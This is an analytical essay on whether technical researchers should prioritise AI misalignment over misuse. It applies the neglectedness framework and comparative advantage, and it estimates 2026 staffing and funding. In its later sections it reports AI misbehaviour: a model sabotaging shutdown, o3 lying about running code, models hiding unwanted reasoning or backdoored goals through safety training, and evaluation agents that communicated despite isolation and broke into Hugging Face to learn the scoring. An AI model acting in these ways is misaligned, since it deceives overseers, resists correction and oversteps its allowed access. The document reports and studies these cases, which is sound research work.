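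Indirect effort, meaning work that helps with a problem but is done for another purpose, complicates the count further. In 80,000 Hours' example, few researchers try to prevent ageing directly, but most of the progress has probably come from the much larger field of biomedical research. In its 2017 revision of the framework, 80,000 Hours stopped including indirect effort in its neglectedness scores because it had proved impractical to measure. It lowers the tractability score instead, since doubling direct effort achieves less when others are already doing most of the work.

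Either method gives the right answer if used consistently. Suppose 10,000 people do equally useful work that helps against AI misuse, but only 100 of them do it for that purpose. Suppose another 100 people would solve 0.1% of the problem. Someone who counts all 10,000 would call this a 1% increase in people, while someone who counts only the 100 would call it a doubling, but both would calculate that each additional person solves 0.001% of the problem.

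Combining one head count with the tractability that belongs to the other gives the wrong answer. Someone who used the head count of 100 with the tractability for 10,000 would conclude that a 1% increase, which is one person, solves 0.1% of the problem. That is a hundred times too much. The opposite mistake makes misuse look a hundred times less worthwhile than it is.

People who defend the allocation claim are at some risk of the second mistake, because they count every police officer and intelligence analyst whose work might help against misuse. If they do so, they should estimate what a 1% increase in all those people would achieve. They should also count indirect effort on misalignment, such as the work that engineers do to make commercial models follow instructions. Comparing everyone who indirectly works against misuse with only the people who call themselves alignment researchers would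 exaggerate the difference. (How many people work on misalignment in 2026 is a separate question.)

Scale and resources must also refer to the same problem. In the worked example, someone who combined the scale of developer-side safeguards with the 10,000 people working on all misuse would undervalue work on safeguards by a factor of 100. Some fields have a lot of money but few staff. 80,000 Hours counts whichever is larger, treating about $100,000 a year as equal to one full-time worker. By that rule, a problem with 1,000 staff and an annual budget of $10 billion is as crowded as one with 100,000 staff.

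Future effort is harder to include. Cotton-Barratt's calculations assume that other funders' plans don't depend on what a new contributor does. But early work may attract more people by showing that progress is possible, or others may do less because somebody has already taken the best opportunities. If governments are about to hire thousands of specialists in AI misuse, today's head count makes the problem look more neglected than it is. The second premise of the allocation claim partly relies on a prediction of this kind. 80,000 Hours has no general solution and advises people to consider where resources are going as well as where they are now.

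### Whether the formula adds anything

The forum's entry on the framework links to dozens of posts about it, many of them critical. The most basic complaint is that the formula is true by definition. It multiplies and divides by the same quantity, so it would hold just as well if any other quantity replaced the percentage increase in people. Good done per extra person is what matters, and critics say we should estimate that directly.

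Cotton-Barratt conceded in *Prospecting for Gold* that the factorisation is mathematically trivial and seems only to complicate things, but argued that the separate factors are easier to interpret and measure. A researcher can start by counting the people working on alignment, whereas few people could directly estimate what fraction of the problem one person would solve in a year. Cotton-Barratt had also arrived at a product of scale, tractability and neglectedness unintentionally in 2014, while modelling the value of research on problems of unknown difficulty. Neglectedness has a substantive meaning in that model because it comes from an assumption about how the chance of success changes as work accumulates.

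The complaint is still partly right, because we can use a head count to estimate the value of another person only if we also have a view on how returns diminish. When we have good evidence about what an extra person would achieve, we should use it instead of the formula, as 80,000 Hours accepts for health programmes with measured results. In original research, nobody knows how long a discovery will take, so a direct estimate would usually be another guess.

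A related objection is that the formula breaks down if nobody works on a problem, since adding the first person would be an infinite percentage increase. This matters little in practice, because the formula describes small additions to an existing field, and 80,000 Hours normally assumes that any problem already receives at least $1 million a year.

Critics also find it odd to assume that people choose the most useful tasks within a field but choose badly between fields. If people chose equally well in both cases, a crowded field would probably be crowded for good reason. The best reply is that people do choose less well between fields. A virologist compares possible experiments all the time but may never have compared virology with AI alignment. This claim about how people choose careers could still be wrong for a problem that many capable people have considered and rejected.

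### When more people make the next one more useful

The strongest objections concern cases where returns don't diminish. In *A cause can be too neglected*, the forum user saulius describes looking for neglected animal welfare problems, such as the treatment of fish used as bait, and at first seeing it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on them. Saulius later saw a disadvantage too, because the first person to work on a problem has no earlier researchers to learn from. A commenter on Kwa's post similarly thought that adapting to extreme heat looked promising, but then could find no organisation to fund. Each of the first few people in a field may therefore make the next one more productive.

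Politics provides other examples. A forum post called *neglectedness is overrated* argues that support for a cause often attracts more support, as each additional protester makes a demonstration harder to ignore. Some efforts achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. If a campaign needs 51 votes in a legislature and has 20, one more vote won't change the law by itself. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (2022), Côté and Steuwer argue that effective altruists' methods for assessing charities make an assumption about the size of benefits that is false in many contexts, which they call "the problem of marginalism".

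80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm for whole problem areas, and that increasing returns are more common within organisations or when an area is very small. A threshold also matters less if nobody knows where it is, for the reason Cotton-Barratt gave. These replies apply better to alignment research than to some responses to misuse. Nobody knows how much work alignment will take, but campaigners for a law against a dangerous use of AI may know roughly how many more votes they need.

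Returns can also be constant. Kwa gives the example of a pile of rubbish in a back garden, where each person who helps can carry away about as much as the one before. Reviewing accounts that an AI company has flagged for possible misuse might be similar. If every reviewer can check 50 accounts a day and there are plenty left, the thousandth reviewer is as useful as the tenth. Giving this work a low rating because many people already do it would then be a mistake.

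*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) shows that if returns are constant, a 1% increase in a larger workforce achieves proportionally more, so tractability rises exactly as fast as neglectedness falls. The formula still gives the right answer, but tractability no longer means what people expect, because the problem appears to become easier as more people work on it.

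They therefore offer an alternative that uses two quantities. The first is the average progress per unit of work, which is the whole problem divided by the total work needed to solve it. The second, which they call leverage, is the progress an extra unit of work would make now, divided by that average. If a problem will take 10,000 researcher-years, the average year solves 0.01% of it. If one more year would now solve 0.05%, leverage is 5. Leverage falls as people finish the easy work if returns are diminishing, but stays at 1 if returns are constant, however many people have joined.

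Leverage better describes what neglectedness is supposed to capture, because a field can employ many people and still have easy work left to do. For misuse, we can't tell from the number of police officers whether the people already there have done the easy work that a machine learning researcher could do. But leverage is harder to estimate, because it requires a figure for all the work needed to solve the problem, which nobody has for alignment. MacAskill and colleagues themselves call Cotton-Barratt's definitions "perfectly sensible" and useful in many contexts. A reasonable compromise is to start with the head count and then check whether the remaining work gets harder as more people do it.

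### Ratings of research areas in 2022

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), a post co-written by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, was an early attempt to apply the framework within AI safety. It covered research areas suited to machine learning experiments and rated each area's importance, neglectedness and tractability with one to three dots, shown as numbers in the table.

| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
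|---|---|---|---|
| Making models averse to seeking power | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Resistance to adversarial inputs | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Detecting anomalies | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Clearer expressions of uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Detecting hidden "trojan" behaviour | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Transparency (understanding how models work inside) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
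| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Machine learning to improve leaders' judgement | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Most of the neglectedness ratings reflected rough impressions of how many people worked in each area. Only "a handful" worked on making models averse to seeking power, and nobody worked on automated moral philosophy. Resistance to adversarial inputs was much more crowded. One paper on it had more than 10,000 citations, while the leading paper on anomaly detection had just over 1,000. Transparency had many researchers and tens of millions of dollars from the American military research agency DARPA, but according to Hendrycks's post it had repeatedly missed its own goals.

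The variation in scores among these areas is another reason to be careful with totals for whole problems. For instance, transparency and honest AI could both help expose a deceptive system, but honest AI scored two dots higher for neglectedness and one dot higher for tractability.

Cyberdefence, the area closest to preventing misuse, scored as high as any other area, with dots adding up to 8 out of 9, the same as honest AI, moral decision-making and making models averse to seeking power. Adding the dots assumes that each one represents the same multiple on every factor, but the post gave no such values. The post gave cyberdefence the top neglectedness rating because security researchers were short of computing power. This is a strange reason, because an extra researcher would not have relieved that shortage and might have made it worse.

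## Comparative advantage and who should do which work

Counting the people who work on each problem ignores differences in skill, such as those between machine learning researchers and police analysts. The allocation claim's fourth premise is that technical researchers contribute more to work on misalignment than to work on misuse. The natural defence of that premise is comparative advantage, an idea that the English economist David Ricardo applied to foreign trade in 1817. Ricardo supposed that Portugal could make both wine and cloth with less labour than England, but that its advantage was larger in wine. Portugal would still do better to make wine and trade some of it for English cloth, because its workers could get more cloth that way than by weaving it themselves.

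In this story, Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning it produces more of each with the same labour. Comparative advantage depends instead on what each producer gives up to make a good, which Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* calls the opportunity cost.

*Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (80,000 Hours, 2018) defines personal fit as how productive someone would be in a job in the long term, compared with the other people likely to take it. Personal fit therefore concerns one job at a time, while comparative advantage always involves at least two. Neglectedness differs from both because it is a fact about a problem and is the same for everyone.

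### A researcher and a security official

Suppose a machine learning researcher and a security official could each spend a year on alignment or on preventing misuse, with these invented results:

| Person | Alignment work | Misuse prevention | Alignment work given up per unit of misuse prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researcher | 10 | 6 | 1.67 |
| Security official | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

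The researcher is better at both tasks. But for each unit of misuse prevention, the researcher gives up five times as much alignment work as the official does, so the official has the comparative advantage in misuse prevention and the researcher has it in alignment. If they divide the work accordingly, they produce 10 units of alignment and 3 of misuse prevention. The researcher could produce those 3 units of misuse prevention in half a year, but would then have time for only 5 units of alignment. Even if the official worked on alignment all year, they would together produce 6 units of alignment instead of 10.

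This shows which division wastes less effort, but not how much of each kind of work the world needs. Suppose a unit of misuse prevention is worth v units of alignment work. The researcher does more good on alignment if v is below 1.67 (10 > 6v), and the official does more good on misuse prevention if v is above 0.33 (3v > 1). Between those values, each should work where they have a comparative advantage. Above 1.67 both should work on misuse, and below 0.33 both should work on alignment. Someone can therefore accept every number in the table and still want the researcher to work on misuse, if they think one more unit of misuse prevention is worth three units of alignment work.

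Who should do which work depends on the value of the next unit of each kind of work, which usually falls as more of it gets done. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with two people, Carlie and Dave. Carlie would do 2 units of good as a researcher and 7 in outreach, while Dave would do 1 as a researcher and 4 in outreach. If there is plenty of room in both roles, both should do outreach, and comparative advantage makes no difference. If there is room for only one person in each, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, which achieves 8 units instead of the 6 they would achieve the other way round. Dave would do more good in outreach, but he gives up only 3 units by doing research, whereas Carlie would give up 5.

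80,000 Hours concludes that Dave has a comparative advantage in research. By Ricardo's measure, Carlie has it, because she gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research and Dave gives up 4. The results differ because 80,000 Hours defines comparative advantage as the job in which a person does the most good once people coordinate. That definition suits a fixed number of jobs that each take one person, while Ricardo's ratio suits work that people can divide as finely as they like. The two measures agree about the researcher and the official if a unit of each kind of work is worth the same, but ratios can mislead people who are choosing between actual jobs.

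### Whether the official will do the other task

The division also fails if the official does something else. In the example with one post of each kind, suppose Dave takes the outreach post whatever Carlie does. Carlie would then achieve nothing in outreach and 2 units in research, so she should do research. Similarly, suppose the security official is assigned to tax fraud, leaving nobody to prevent AI misuse. The first 3 units of misuse prevention might then be worth 2 units of alignment each. The researcher could produce those 3 units in half a year, which would do as much good as 6 units of alignment. Half a year of alignment work would produce only 5.

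According to 80,000 Hours, comparative advantage matters only when other people respond to one's choices. They need to know what work is missing, be willing to switch, and roughly agree about what is valuable. This is a serious problem for the allocation claim, because police forces don't decide whom to hire by looking at what alignment researchers are doing. Researchers should mostly take the work of security institutions as given and ask what it leaves undone. The answer may still be alignment, but that depends on what the institutions do, not on the researcher's greater talent for alignment.

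The table also treats skills as fixed. If retraining raised the official's output of alignment work from 1 unit a year to 5, the official would give up 1.67 units of alignment for each unit of misuse prevention, the same as the researcher, and neither would have a comparative advantage. Few officials could retrain that well, but a student choosing between degrees in machine learning and security does not yet have fixed skills in either field. *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it common sense that a major career change is better suited to people just starting out than to those with experience in a field.

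Learning a job by doing it can also be worthwhile. In *Some stories about comparative advantage* (2014), Kuhn describes running a student effective altruism group despite being a poor fit. Its early events gave people little reason to attend, but others joined, and the group eventually had a board of six or eight people. Kuhn was glad to have ignored comparative advantage. This example suggests that a poor fit is a weaker objection when nobody else would start the work, although one success doesn't show that ignoring comparative advantage is usually wise.

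### Dividing misuse prevention into tasks

"Misuse prevention" covers very different jobs, including casework (such as tracing a criminal group and arresting its members) and building developer-side safeguards. The official has neither the access nor the skill to build those safeguards, so splitting the column in two would show that the official's strength is entirely in casework.

| Person | Alignment work | Casework | Developer-side safeguards |
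|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researcher | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Security official | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The official should still do casework in most circumstances, and the researcher should still leave it to the official. But only the researcher can build safeguards, no matter how many officials there are. As before, each unit of safeguards means giving up 1.67 units of alignment, so the researcher should build the next unit of safeguards whenever it is worth more than 1.67 units of alignment. Comparing the researcher with the official doesn't help with this choice, because the official will be doing casework either way.

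If security institutions are better placed to handle misuse, that is therefore a reason to leave casework to them, but not a reason to avoid technical work on safeguards. Some work on misalignment also suits officials. For example, if the law required AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their systems, inspectors and lawyers would probably enforce it better than machine learning researchers. Misalignment and misuse each involve many tasks, so comparative advantage should be judged for each task rather than for either problem as a whole.

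### Hard cases

Technical researchers also differ from one another. A researcher who trained as a biologist might produce 8 units of alignment work in a year, or 12 units of safeguards against biological weapons, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. This researcher gives up only 0.67 units of alignment work for each unit of safeguards, so should be among the first to work on safeguards.

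According to 80,000 Hours, Greg Lewis, a qualified doctor, studied how much good doctors do and decided that clinical medicine was not where he could have the most impact. He chose to work on biological risks partly because few other researchers in the effective altruism community had medical training. A rare combination of skills is most valuable when a job needs one person to have both skills. If a company can hire a biologist to write the test questions and an engineer to run them, someone who can do both has less of an advantage.

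A cryptographer with no background in machine learning may be a poor alignment researcher but very good at protecting an AI company's models from theft. This work reduces misuse, and some of it would also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself off the company's servers. The cryptographer can reasonably choose it without deciding which risk is larger. It is more useful to ask whether the company could easily hire someone else as good.

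The hardest case may be a machine learning researcher who already works for an intelligence service. This person has a security clearance, colleagues who trust their judgement, and access to secret reports about attackers, none of which an outsider can acquire quickly. Moving to an AI company might triple the researcher's alignment output. But the agency could lose the only employee who can explain to its caseworkers what a new model can do, and government salaries might make a replacement hard to find. The researcher should probably stay, even though the allocation claim, read as advice to every technical researcher, implies that they should leave.

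### Choosing within a community

Comparative advantage is more useful among people who respond to one another. Effective altruists have written about it because many of them share aims and know one another's plans. In a simple "single-player" analysis, people compare what they would achieve in a job with what the person hired in their place would achieve. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) argues that people in a community that coordinates should instead work wherever their comparative advantage over the other members is greatest.

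80,000 Hours used this reasoning in its early days, when Benjamin Todd and his colleague Matt were each considering whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more. Todd became chief executive, although he might have done more good by earning money if Matt's choice had not mattered.

80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* warns that single-player thinking can lead people to look for jobs that nobody else would do. If others in the community share their values, someone will probably fill the most important posts anyway. People should instead ask how the community should distribute its members, and help move it towards that distribution. Using the allocation claim as advice to a whole profession risks the same mistake. The first hundred researchers to leave misuse for misalignment might do a lot of good, but if everyone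 followed them, nobody would build safeguards against misuse. It would be better to ask what share of technical researchers should work on each problem.

Few people know enough about everyone else's abilities to work out their own comparative advantage. 80,000 Hours suggests asking hiring managers how good the other candidates are and what those candidates would do if they didn't get the job. If the runner-up for a job on safeguards would do excellent alignment work after being turned down, a researcher who takes the job also frees the runner-up to do that work.

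People also compare themselves with the wrong group. An alignment researcher whose friends are all better at alignment may decide to do something else, even though hardly anyone outside that circle could do the work. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* describes inconsistent comparisons like this as a common error. West concludes in *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* (2022) that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. 80,000 Hours advises people to start with the job in which they would do the most good if nobody else's plans changed, and to adjust for comparative advantage only as far as they have evidence about it.

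### Critch's case for looking beyond alignment

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that technical researchers concentrate too much on making one AI system do what one user (a person or a united institution) wants. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call this single/single delegation. They expect this arrangement not to last, because once one company can make a powerful system do what it wants, others will try to share control of the system or build their own. Many people will then depend on many systems that affect one another, as competing firms' trading algorithms affected one another in the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010.

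Critch and Krueger acknowledge that people might manage this without new technology, as countries did in 1987 when they agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They still think it wise to prepare technical solutions in advance. Their agenda describes 29 research directions but doesn't rank them.

Later that year Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, did give ratings. They cover ten areas and are, in Critch's words, "entirely subjective". Five of them show the pattern, with all scores out of 10:

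| Research area | Helpfulness in preventing extinction-level risks | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a user's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability (understanding how models work) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
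| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Robustness scores low on neglect because companies can't sell unreliable products, which gives them a strong incentive to work on it. Critch thinks computer scientists help most by showing, before governments impose a rule, that companies could meet it. This makes it harder for companies to dismiss the rule as impossible. Critch still sees value in some research on individual systems, and gives a high score to interpretability, which Critch classes as single/single work.

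In March 2021 Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, which includes a story about companies that gradually hand over all their work to AI. Each board supervises its systems less and less to keep up with its rivals, until the companies use up resources people need to survive. In the discussion that followed, Critch argued that technology companies will try hard to make AI do what they want anyway, so one more researcher would do more good by studying how AI-run companies and countries can bargain and cooperate. His argument about alignment has the same form as the allocation claim's argument about misuse.

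Christiano replied that the systems in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense. A system that keeps its board happy from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. The companies in the story try to control their systems and fail, so better alignment methods could have saved them. Another commenter argued that honest AI advisers would warn the American and Chinese governments of a coming disaster, and that both are powerful enough to force a slowdown. Aligned systems could also do much of the research on cooperation themselves.

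These replies are persuasive about the story as Critch told it. A strong commercial motive to solve a problem doesn't guarantee a solution, in alignment or in police work. The replies are weaker where AI systems faithfully serve people who don't mind harming everyone else. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argues that no technical field, including alignment, is certain to help humanity regardless of how people apply it. David Krueger makes the related point in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* that aligning AI with its developers could concentrate power to an extreme degree, while aligning it with each user could produce something like anarchy.

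Rohin Shah guessed that alignment was still the better choice for technical research, other things being equal, but that each person's interests would matter more. Critch agreed emphatically about interests and was not asking established alignment researchers to change fields. Critch's advice was mainly for newcomers, who give up less by choosing another field because they have not yet built expertise in alignment.

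In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), Critch estimated about a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first very advanced AI systems and die out. He gave another 50% chance that people would survive this stage but gradually cede the economy to machines and die out later, partly because some of those in charge would accept being replaced. These are one person's guesses and far higher than most estimates. Critch considered loss of control much more imminent than when he began working on it in 2012, but also much less neglected. He spent a day or a day and a half each week on it and focused mainly on a healthcare company, hoping that industries that serve people would have a commercial interest in keeping them alive.

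## How neglected misalignment is in 2026

Misalignment is far less neglected than it was in 2015, when Open Philanthropy found only a few small institutes working on it. But the allocation claim only requires the field to be small compared with the police forces and agencies that work on misuse. Current estimates of the field's size range from about 1,000 people to a few thousand, mostly because they include different groups.

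### How many people work on it

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives the lowest estimate for misalignment, with "probably around 1,000" people working on AI alignment and control. (Control means keeping a model from doing harm even if its goals are bad.) For many other risks, 80,000 Hours thinks the number is in the tens. If those include the risk that someone uses AI to seize power, at least one kind of misuse is more neglected than misalignment.

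*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives a more detailed count. McAleese searched for AI safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then guessed how many full-time staff each one had from its website, LinkedIn and published work. The total in September 2025 was about 1,100, with 600 people in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from McAleese's estimate of 400 for 2022. A revised version of the post gives 604 technical staff at 67 active organisations and a growth rate of about 21% a year. At that rate, there would be about 770 technical staff by December 2026.

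This count doesn't separate misalignment from misuse. When a reader asked about this, McAleese replied that most of the technical staff work on topics such as alignment, robustness and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules), which cover both risks. The list's categories don't separate them either. The one that sounds closest to misuse, AI security, has only 21 people, and six of them are at Palisade Research, whose best-known experiments concern misalignment. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes one in which an OpenAI model tried to sabotage attempts to shut it down.

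Readers of McAleese's post found both overcounting and undercounting. One, who worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people McAleese had listed there did relevant work. Another, who does technical safety research at a university, expected the undercounting to be larger than the overcounting, because many academics work on AI safety without belonging to an organisation that uses the name. A third noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen since the 2022 version. If that pattern continued, the true number in 2025 would be 50% to 100% higher than the count. McAleese attributed part of the rise to a change of method. The new version uses each organisation's current staff count for every year since it began, so Google DeepMind appears to have had 30 safety researchers in 2010.

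80,000 Hours also suspects an undercount, and estimates that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks, though not all of them on AI systems that seek power. When a reader asked its co-founder Benjamin Todd for separate figures for misalignment and misuse, he said 80,000 Hours had commissioned some estimates from a superforecaster, but they were still unpublished. For misalignment, he was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on knowing the organisations in the field.

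### Safety staff at AI companies

Safety staff at AI companies are the hardest part of the field to count. McAleese's list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and includes only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made her own rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), and concluded that companies' investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside their spending on more powerful systems. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees (3.4%) at the same three companies and xAI. In the summary, OpenAI has roughly 200 safety staff and xAI has two or three.

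OpenAI therefore has either 15 safety staff or about 200, depending on whose count we use. Mentat points out that a "safety" job might involve alignment research, testing models for weaknesses, removing abusive users or writing policy. The larger figure probably includes many people who deal with everyday misuse. The choice of count makes proportionally less difference to the whole field. If we replace McAleese's 85 people at the three companies with Olson's 373, the technical total rises from 604 to 892.

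| Estimate | Group | Number | Misalignment only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, ranking of problems | People working on alignment and control | About 1,000 | Yes |
| Todd | People working on misalignment | Thousands | Yes |
| McAleese | Staff of AI safety organisations, including policy and advocacy | About 1,100 | No |
| 80,000 Hours, power-seeking AI | People working on major AI risks | A few thousand | No |
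| Olson | Safety staff at four AI companies | About 373 | No |

The two estimates that cover only misalignment are also the ones that rest most on general impressions. Still, a range from 1,000 to 3,000 is narrow enough to be useful. The worked example of the importance, tractability and neglectedness formula assumed that 1,000 people work on misalignment. With 3,000, one more person would do a third as much good, but still about eleven times as much as one more person working on misuse as a whole. (The example's other figures are invented.)

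A head count also doesn't measure whether people are doing the right work. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies on evidence up to June 2026. On existential safety, which includes a company's strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They also questioned the field's reliance on interpretability and on reading models' written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". This criticism also applies outside the companies, since more than a third of the technical staff on McAleese's list work at organisations that mainly do interpretability or evaluation. Their work can reveal that a model has bad goals, but other researchers still have to find out how to give it better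 ones.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looked at publications instead of staff, using an AI model to sort 378 of them from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by title. It found that the share about safety had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. Anthropic's share may have fallen because the company publishes more about its products, rather than because it does less safety research. But the safety field as a whole may be growing more slowly than the rest of AI. One of McAleese's readers estimated from company staff numbers and published papers that work on making AI more capable grows by 30% to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety.

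### Money

Funding has grown faster than the workforce. In 2015 the best-known institutes had about $1 million a year each. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, lists 75 grants worth $240.6 million from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund so far in 2026. The public database behind this figure leaves out some very large grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies AI control. Together with a $10 million grant for a new institute, these bring the total for 2026 to more than $480 million. The total may be higher still, because Coefficient Giving also makes nonpublic grants, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* has no figure for them.

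Funding makes misalignment look less neglected than head count does. 80,000 Hours treats $100,000 a year as equivalent to one worker, so the $351 million from one funder in 2025 is equivalent to about 3,500 workers. This is probably too high, because AI researchers and the computers they use are expensive, some grants cover several years, and some of the money pays for security work that mainly prevents misuse.

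A field can also have more money than people to spend it on. The research organisation FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had obtained commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, the year McAleese counted 15 staff there. If funders are looking for people to support, misalignment is less neglected as a place to donate than as a field to work in. The allocation claim is about researchers, so the head count matters more than the funding.

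Philanthropy explains little of the funding gap between misalignment and misuse. 80,000 Hours estimates that pandemic prevention, which would help against AI-assisted biological attacks, receives about $1 billion a year from philanthropists. That is only about three times what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety and security in 2025. Total spending to prevent the worst pandemics, including government money, is probably several times larger, though still under $10 billion.

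Governments employ few people to work on misalignment. McAleese's list has 75 people at the UK AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but many of them work on misuse or general regulation. Staff numbers do understate what governments contribute, because public agencies also pay for research elsewhere. For example, Britain's research funding agency ARIA has supported work on alignment but appears on the list as one person.

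### What companies have reason to fix

AI companies have a commercial reason to solve part of the problem themselves. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. Such a system is usually safer, but it is also a better product. If a government or foundation pays for alignment work that mainly makes AI more useful, it may only replace work that a company would have done anyway. Guest and colleagues therefore advise public funders to begin with work that reduces large-scale risk the most relative to how much it adds to usefulness. A funder with a large budget would eventually run out of such work and move on to projects with more commercial value.

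Failures that customers notice are the least neglected, because companies have a commercial reason to fix them and don't need a foundation to persuade them. For example, OpenAI acknowledged a major failure after it released a version of GPT-4o that uncritically praised users and their ideas, even potentially reckless ones. But 80,000 Hours points out that models still behave in ways their developers did not intend, even though any company that could prevent this would profit.

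Companies also have reason to stop alignment work too early. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. This can happen because the company collects the revenue while other people bear much of the cost of an accident. Suppose a system earns its developer $1 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, of which the developer would pay $20 billion. The developer expects to gain $800 million from releasing it, but society's expected loss from accidents is $5 billion. More alignment work would be valuable to society long after it had stopped being worthwhile for the company.

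AI companies have a commercial reason to fix some kinds of deception. 80,000 Hours describes an OpenAI model, o3, that sometimes claimed to have run code on a laptop when it had no way to do so. A customer who pays for finished work will eventually discover this kind of lie and complain. But if a system behaved well only because it recognised that people were watching, customers would have nothing to complain about. They might even prefer it to a more honest system that made its faults obvious.

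The cheapest commercial fix, training away visible misbehaviour, could make misalignment worse. OpenAI researchers found that models trained not to think about unwanted actions could learn to hide those thoughts and still take the actions. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers deliberately gave models simple malicious goals, and the models kept those goals through standard safety training while appearing harmless. A company that judged its models only by visible behaviour would have considered both problems solved.

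Companies have even less reason to work on failures that appear only in stronger systems. Developers commonly train models by having people rate the models' answers, which works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A company needs a better method once its models do work that its staff can't judge, but it may not want to pay for one years in advance, particularly if a rival could copy it. But this reason for neglect weakens as such systems get closer to market, and companies already employ people to study the problem. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, for example, try to find out what a model is doing without relying on its answers.

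Commercial incentives therefore make some alignment work less neglected than the estimate of 1,000 people suggests, because thousands of engineers improve the same behaviour while building products. But these incentives are weaker for failures that are hidden, far off or mostly harmful to outsiders. Such failures are the strongest reason for another technical researcher to choose misalignment, though the counts don't measure how many of the 1,000 already work on them.

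### AI agents as alignment researchers

Counts of people also leave out the work AI systems now do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents acting as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

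AI agents could make an additional human much less valuable for some tasks. Suppose agents do as much of this work as 9,000 people would, alongside 1,000 human researchers. If returns are logarithmic, one more person doing the same work adds a tenth as much as they would have without the agents. A person who directs a team of agents might achieve more than any researcher could without them, but then the scarce skill is deciding what the agents should do.

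Agents seem to be much worse at that. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, for 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would average 50%, but it would reach 60% on 92 pairs about one time in 25, so the best of several models could have scored that high by luck. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), two scored near chance and one scored below it.

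The two results are compatible because the agents at Anthropic worked on failures that people had already defined and could measure. Measurements are unreliable when a system hides its goals during tests. It also isn't clear that methods for small models will work on much more capable ones. For now, automation makes measurable alignment work less neglected and leaves a shortage of people who can judge which problems matter and whether a solution actually works. Agents can also help build safeguards against misuse, so their work isn't by itself a reason to prioritise one problem over the other.

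### Two incidents in July 2026

Until recently, most evidence about misaligned AI came from experiments that affected nobody outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". A report by the evaluation organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

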